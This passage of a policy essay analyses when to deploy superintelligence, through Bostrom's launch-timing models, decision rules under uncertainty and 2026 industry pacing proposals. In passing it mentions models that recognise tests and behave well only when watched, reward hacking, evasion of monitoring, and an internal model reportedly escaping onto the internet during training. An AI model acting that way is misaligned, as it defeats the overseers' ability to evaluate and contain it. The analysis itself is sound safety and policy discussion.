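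The last column suggests that the rate of safety progress, *g*, matters more than the launch date. With progress of 5% a year, waiting for the best moment instead of launching at once adds 74 years to life expectancy. Doubling the rate to 10% adds another 136 years. Any estimate of *g* is partly a forecast of how much society will spend on safety research and how well that research will go.

Someone who repeats the calculation every year will not keep postponing the launch if the risk falls as expected. After a year in which it falls by 10%, the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years, exactly a year less than before. But a wrong forecast of *g* can postpone the launch indefinitely. A planner who expects a 10% fall every year, and never gets one, will calculate a wait of 9.4 years every time. The planner can avoid this by estimating *g* from the progress researchers have actually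 made.

Bostrom describes two other ways that deployment could be postponed forever. People often give immediate downsides far more weight than distant ones, so they may think "not today" each time a launch date arrives. Each new group of people in charge may also be healthy enough to prefer waiting. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could still delay forever.

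### The death rate while people wait

The value of *m*₀ is a weak point in the simple model. Setting it at 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but only by assuming that everyone is equally likely to die each year, whatever their age. Among 8 billion people, that means about 200 million deaths in the first year. The real number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or slightly under 0.8% of the population.

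The rule depends heavily on the death rate around the time of the launch. Suppose that rate is 1%, which allows for today's population getting older. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 8.0%, and the best wait rises from 9.4 to 17.3 years. Following the simple model would therefore mean launching much too early, even by the values it assumes.

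Several other inputs are also forecasts of what people will do. Each row of this table changes one of them in the same example, with *m*₀ at 1/40 unless otherwise noted.

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| War, engineered diseases or other dangers double the death rate | 4.3 years |
| Better medicine halves the death rate | 15.3 years |
| Only a tenth of people get the life-extending treatment | 11.5 years |
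| The treatment adds only 20 years | 19.5 years |

Medical progress without superintelligence is a serious objection to hurrying, because it would let more people survive a long wait. In one scenario Bostrom models, AGI already exists, deploying it immediately would carry an 80% risk, and the best pause is 6.3 years. The best pause rises to 18 years if medicine first lowers everyone's mortality to that of a 20-year-old, and to 34 years if people also care more about the distant future. Even a treatment that is only expected within five years could justify waiting for decades.

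Bostrom replies that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that getting treatments to most of the world would be difficult. AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress, which is a reason to pause late, when such AI is available. He also argues that a sudden change in mortality around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase. These points are reasonable, but he never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is. His main results omit this possibility, so they are biased towards launching early.

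### Impatience, better lives and caution

A long life is worth less today to someone who cares less about distant years. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, *ρ*, which is added to *m*₀ in the denominator of the rule:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀ + *ρ*).

With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth as much as 32.6 undiscounted ones, and 40 expected years are worth 18.2. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

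Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. People may also be reluctant to risk the years they already expect to live. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom models this caution by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before, based on estimates from health economics. The following table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

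| Version | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| And life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| And people are cautious | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

A higher discount rate can make the best deployment date later or earlier. If life after success is no better than today's, a higher rate favours waiting, because the main benefit lies far in the future. If life after success is twice as good, impatient people want the improvement sooner, and raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

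Even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching at every level of risk, because the better the future, the more valuable it is to improve the chance of reaching it. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress that cuts the risk by 10% a year, launching would even then be justified only once the risk had fallen to 34%.

### Who gains from an early launch

An average hides large differences between people. Assuming a constant risk of death for each person, the same starting risk and rate of progress, and no discounting, someone expected to live eight more years would want to launch immediately, while someone expected to live 60 more would want to wait almost 13 years. The poor may also have more to gain and less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their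 populations are younger.

Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life. This view would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom answers that old age would be very different if medicine restored people's health. The paper also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

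This argument assumes that the worst off will get the treatment. In the earlier table, restricting treatment to a tenth of people lengthened the wait by only about two years, because the model adds up years of life regardless of who gets them. For someone who knows they will be excluded, a launch brings risk and no extra years, so under the same model they should oppose it at any date. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and people may benefit more than others but leaves this outside the paper's scope. Anyone who uses the model to argue on behalf of the poor therefore first needs a forecast of who will have access.

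The outcome could also be worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines could do every job better, though this wouldn't rule out cruelty. The model can't represent such a future, because in it life after a successful launch always has positive quality.

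### Pausing once the system exists

Researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the time until AGI is available from a deliberate pause before deploying it. In the fuller model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

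In one scenario, AGI is five years away, launching today would carry a 50% risk, and that risk falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives, when it is 29.5%. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years and cuts the risk to 15.4%.

Those 1.3 years are exactly how long the two periods of fast progress last. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks in the main table, the best policy in the model includes a pause in 44 cases, and in 32 of them the pause ends at one of the assumed changes in the rate of progress. The length of the pause therefore depends mostly on the assumption about how soon safety research will slow down. A developer should keep measuring progress and continue the pause while safety research is progressing quickly, rather than plan on 1.3 years.

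Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment. If AGI could be built immediately in the same scenario, the best plan would be to build it and then pause for about four years. The launch would still come 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed, at a risk of just under 20%.

But this plan relies heavily on the pause. If competition forces developers to deploy as soon as AGI exists, the risk is 50% after rushing and 29.5% without rushing. Suppose that a pause either lasts as planned or collapses at once, and that rushing doesn't change the probability of either. Under the paper's own settings for discounting, quality and caution, rushing improves the expected outcome by less than 1% if the pause holds and worsens it by 23% if it collapses. Rushing is then worthwhile only if the pause has at least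 a 96% chance of holding.

Few forecasters would be that confident. Bostrom considers three kinds of pause:

- *The leading developer uses up its lead.* This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the paper puts current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to cooperate.
- *A government imposes a moratorium.* It could last longer, perhaps too long. An exemption for national security could move the work to the military, where there is less public oversight.
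- *Countries agree on a ban.* Strict enforcement closes the loopholes but makes a permanent ban more likely. Weak enforcement leaves development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

A pause can also increase the later danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while development is on hold, AI may advance very suddenly when the pause ends. The paper doesn't put probabilities on any of these outcomes, and says that its calculations alone don't support any particular policy. The slogan is therefore best read as advice for a world where a pause is already reliable. Where it isn't, making a pause reliable should come before hurrying towards AGI.

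### Letting test results set the date

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous the system is, unlike in the earlier ones. Bostrom assumes that when AGI becomes available, its risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time.

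The average risk across the seven possibilities is 50%. If the system were tested before any safety work, a pass would lower that average to about 20%, because dangerous systems rarely pass, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date.

If AGI is five years away and safety progresses at the faster rate, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing still improves the overall outcome in the model, because systems that look safe start helping people sooner.

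These benefits depend on people acting on the test results, so a company that launches on schedule whatever the tests show gains nothing from them. The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often, which would not be true of a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones poses a related problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises. A planner runs AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, and must decide when to switch it off. The answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

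A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 8% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Switching it off ends both the growth and the risk. One more year of AI makes every later year 8% richer but brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth eight times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing that year then cancels out the 8% gain.

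Suppose a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption at the start. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 37.5 years. People end up 20 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is 31%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about five years, with a total risk of 5%. People are only 50% richer by then, but further growth would add little to their well-being.

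According to Bostrom, Jones also finds that the planner should accept far more risk if AI reduces mortality, because longer life doesn't lose its value as quickly as extra consumption does. The two models suit different dangers. A single risk at launch fits a system that either turns out to be safe or quickly takes over, while a yearly risk fits dangers that continue for as long as people use AI, such as engineered pandemics. Waiting for a safe launch date wouldn't remove those continuing dangers.

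### Counting future generations

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom also describes, ignores individual lifespans and maximises the chance that humanity survives. Waiting exposes humanity to a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, *b*, and a safe superintelligence would end that risk. If the launch risk again falls at rate *r*, the rule becomes

*p*\* = *b*/(*r* + *b*).

This is the earlier rule with extinction in place of ordinary death, and with no risk remaining after a successful launch. Civilisations die out at a much lower rate than people die, so the rule implies a much longer wait. If *b* is 0.1% a year and safety progress cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, humanity should launch only when that risk has fallen to 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes 38 years.

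A government that feared destruction in a war might assume a background risk of 1% a year, and would then accept a launch risk of 8.7%. Better safety techniques could therefore increase the danger to humanity in the short run if they lowered the launch risk from a level that nobody would accept to one that only such a government would accept.

Most people probably care about both themselves and the future. The following table combines the two models, using the same starting risk, progress and background risk, with *m*₀ at 1/40. Future generations have a weight of 1 if their existence matters as much as giving everyone alive today another 1,400 years.

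| Weight on future generations | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 1 | 16 years | 9% |
| 10 | 31 years | 2% |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 38 years | 0.9% |

Even a weight of 1 lengthens the wait by about seven years and halves the risk at launch. Bostrom's own valuation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) implied a weight vastly higher than 10. The mathematician Haggstrom quotes the 2013 paper's claim in *Full speed ahead!* that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies more than a million future lives for every person now alive.

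Haggstrom objects that the newer paper leaves all of this for later work, although policymakers may read it now and take its results literally. In the newer model, a 20% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity, even though the survivors in the second case could rebuild. Bostrom replies that the paper explores one part of a more complex moral view and isn't an overall judgement. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

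The evidence on how much people care about future generations is mixed. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Another mentioned a survey in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But for the model, it only matters whether people give future generations any substantial weight, and planning for nuclear waste suggests that they give them some. The shortest waits before deployment assume a weight of zero, which is therefore hard to defend as a description of what people want.

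People alive today may also want humanity to continue, for their children's sake or for its own. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, because people love their ageing parents as well as their children. He concedes that the wish for humanity to continue for its own sake would need a separate analysis focused on the risk of extinction.

Haggstrom expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to age 1,000, and argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. Bostrom answers that someone can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can use a doctor's calculation and still make the decision. But the patient can refuse the operation, whereas a single developer who launches superintelligence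 decides for everyone, including people who would have chosen to wait.

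## Deciding when the forecasts are weak

Calculating the best launch date requires knowing the risk of catastrophe and how quickly that risk falls, and nobody can estimate either well. The chance *p* that institutions react in time is no easier to estimate. Someone still has to decide, and some ways of deciding depend much less than others on having the right probability.

### Expected value and regret

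Suppose a developer can release a system to everyone now, release it in stages, or wait. *Staged deployment* means giving the system to a small group first and widening access only if that goes well. All the values in this table are invented.

| Choice | Value if institutions adapt | Value if they fail | Regret if they adapt | Regret if they fail | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −20 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
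| Deploy in stages | 7 | −4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

*Regret* is the value of the best choice in a given situation minus the value of the choice the developer made. If institutions fail, waiting is best, with a value of 1, so a developer who released in stages and got −4 has a regret of 5. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged deployment. The rule doesn't require estimates of how likely each situation is.

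Expected value does need a probability. If *p* is the chance that institutions adapt, the options are worth:

- Deploy now: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- Deploy in stages: 7*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 4
- Wait: 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Deploying in stages is best when *p* is between 50% and 84%. The developer should wait if *p* is lower and deploy now if it is higher. Forecasters don't have to agree on *p*, since a panel that says 55% and a panel that says 80% should both favour stages. More forecasting is worth doing only if it might move *p* out of the range. It makes sense to work out these thresholds before asking for forecasts.

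Minimax regret leads to staging whether *p* is 5% or 95%, which is a drawback when forecasters do know something about *p*. At 95%, deploying now has an expected value of 8.5 and staging only 6.45. Adding an option that nobody takes can also change the recommendation. For example, suppose a permanent ban is available, worth 0 if institutions would have adapted and 6 if they would have failed. The largest regret from staging rises to 10, the ban's is also 10, and waiting's is still 8, so the recommendation changes to waiting. Yet with the ban available, waiting would not have the highest expected value at any probability. Minimax regret is therefore safer as a secondary check than as the only rule, and it helps most when the plausible values of *p* fall on both sides of a threshold.

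A more pessimistic rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here is waiting. Applied consistently, this rule would block nearly every new technology, since almost any of them could go wrong. Despite its title, RAND's commentary *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends something milder than this rule, that national security leaders be ready to adapt their plans as events unfold.

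### What a delay can teach

Waiting is worth more than the table shows if the developer learns something in the meantime. Suppose *p* is 60%, so staging is best, with an expected value of 2.6. The developer could first hold a drill in which regulators and companies respond to a simulated attack. Suppose the drill correctly predicts, 80% of the time, whether institutions will adapt. A good result raises *p* to 86%, and the developer deploys now. A bad result lowers it to 27%, and the developer waits. Acting on the result has an expected value of 3.76, which is 1.16 more than staging, so the drill is worth holding if the delay lowers the expected value by less than 1.16.

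A drill that is right only 60% of the time would not help the developer decide here, because even a bad result would lower *p* only to 50%, where staging is still as good as waiting. Delaying to learn more makes sense only if some possible result would change the decision.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes years of AI policy in similar terms. While AI's effects were still hard to see, many safety advocates pushed for measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. Being able to react quickly later is useful only if somebody eventually reacts, and Amodei now considers these measures insufficient.

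### When a release is irreversible

The value of −4 for a failed staged release assumes that the developer can stop after the first stage. Let *u* be the chance that stopping is impossible, in which case the full loss of 20 follows. If institutions fail, staging is then worth

−4(1 − *u*) − 20*u* = −4 − 16*u*,

and its largest regret is 5 + 16*u*. That exceeds waiting's 8 once *u* is above 3/16, or about 19%. If stopping is certain to be impossible, staging is a slower way of deploying now, with the same disaster if institutions fail and a smaller benefit if they adapt.

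A release can be hard or impossible to reverse. A developer that lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take them back. Thieves may also copy weights that a developer meant to keep private. Hospitals and firms that have reorganised around a system may oppose its withdrawal.

The danger can also start before the first public stage. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal OpenAI model got onto the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. A plan for staged deployment should therefore also cover training and internal use, and give somebody the authority to stop either one.

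### Scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would matter enormously and would require preparation. Governments would likewise ask which responses to have ready for several possible AI futures, rather than when AGI will arrive.

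A common argument for heavy precaution is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept part of it but point out that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any spending or rule. The harm from bad regulation is also hard to see, since nobody can count the research it prevented. They recommend starting with measures that help in every scenario, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. These measures resemble the staged option in the table, which is tolerable whether institutions adapt or fail.

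Other measures should wait for particular evidence. Sarma and colleagues would base security rules on what a model can do as soon as it exists, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can help workers in response to measured job losses, but they have to build the programmes beforehand, which takes years.

They also want decision-makers to set *reassessment triggers* in advance, which are observable events that would require a plan to be reviewed. Examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Two officials could read the same company data and disagree about how close the second trigger is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who notes that Anthropic's model Claude now "leads"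 26% of AI development tasks. Leading a task may or may not count as substantially automating it.

Sarma and colleagues warn against trip wires that set off an automatic response, because people can't foresee the circumstances and will dispute what crossing a threshold means. They observe that no single AI milestone has dramatically changed policy so far. But that history also gives reason to worry that officials will ignore a trip wire with no consequences. A compromise would be for the trip wire to require a review, with the reviewers and deadline set in advance, and to hold back the next stage of a release until the review is finished. The reviewers could still reach any conclusion.

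### Rules that depend on what rivals have released

AI companies' safety policies set out what each company will do when its models gain dangerous abilities. Some allow weaker safeguards after a rival's risky release, on the grounds that a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to that already created by rivals' systems.

It is reasonable for one company to compare its model's risks with those of models already available, for the same reason that a developer should consider who would replace it. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects few people. But every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose each company may release any system that adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack. Ten releases could then raise the chance by ten points, even if every company kept to its policy.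 If the limit were instead one point above a fixed baseline, with none of these systems in use, the first release could use it up. Clauses about safeguards can work the same way, with the least careful company setting the standard for the rest, and critics say that such clauses let everyone's standards fall together.

A company can also lower its standards without a clause about rivals. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Calvin says "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei answered with a list of cautious decisions, including the delay to Mythos, and thezvi agrees that the company gave up a lot to make them. But if a company acts cautiously without having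 promised to, its rivals have less reason to expect caution next time.

Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's impression of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that engineers care about and that are easy to copy.

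### Changing the baseline by agreement

If all developers accept the same limit, a cautious company need not fear that holding back will let a rival go first. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that ceiling could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. They write that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

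Their proposed yardstick, to be used alongside other tests, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P)

Here P is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*. They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

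Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. The main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. These are the figures as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI:

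| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Reinforcement learning made most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have stopped very little of OpenAI's progress in those years.

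Such a limit could also make models less safe. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's concern that companies would build smaller pretrained models and put them through more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the pretrained models get larger. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, so the lower scores may make them look better behaved than they are.

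Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures.

Members of the AI Futures Project are more favourable to OpenAI's idea. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to words that contain a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also expect an *overhang* of better training methods that companies have discovered but can't yet use, which could cause the sudden advance that Bostrom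 fears after a pause. They still support the proposal, because the overhang does net harm only if that advance outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

Kaplan's figures show convincingly that a limit on loss would be incomplete. They are weaker evidence that it would do harm, because the harm depends on how far companies would shift to reinforcement learning in response. A limit on loss therefore makes more sense as one of several thresholds than as the only one.

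A bigger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Infobae points out that it sets no number or deadline, names no arbiter and gives the government no role. Until the companies settle these terms, none of them has much reason to expect more restraint from its rivals. An agreement between companies may also be illegal. In September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back their products.

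Amodei wants legislation instead. He published his second essay on pacing a few hours before OpenAI's proposal. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his outline would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up part of the lost time.

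American law would still leave foreign rivals unrestricted. According to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months. At a forum in Hong Kong, Chinese experts supported safety controls but rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals.

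In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown. They gave no clear answer, and in practice seemed to want as large a lead as possible. If so, no lead will ever be enough. Officials who argue that the US needs a lead before it slows down should name a figure in advance, so that reaching it triggers a reassessment.

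### Who has standing to decide

AI developers know their systems best and can act fastest, and the White House accord of September leaves most of the work to them. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps its competitors behind it, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule, even if the rule is a good one.

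Amodei wants Congress to set the rules, as do Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders. Casar and Sanders want Congress to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, while Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Altman and Brockman say that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer", but they don't propose a way for society to answer it.

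A national law would also impose risks on people who can't vote for the legislators. Xataka reports that China asked for the United Nations to lead on regulation. Haggstrom goes further and demands the consent of a solid majority of humanity. No existing institution could collect that consent, so insisting on it would in effect mean choosing to wait.

One way to divide the authority is by whether a step is reversible. A company can reasonably decide to run a trial that it can stop, if the people exposed have agreed to take part. It has no better claim than anyone else at risk to decide on a release that endangers everyone and that nobody can undo. Governments have a stronger claim because their voters can remove them, though people in other countries can't. Governments will need independent evaluators inside the companies, or they will have to rely on the developer to tell them whether a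 step is reversible.
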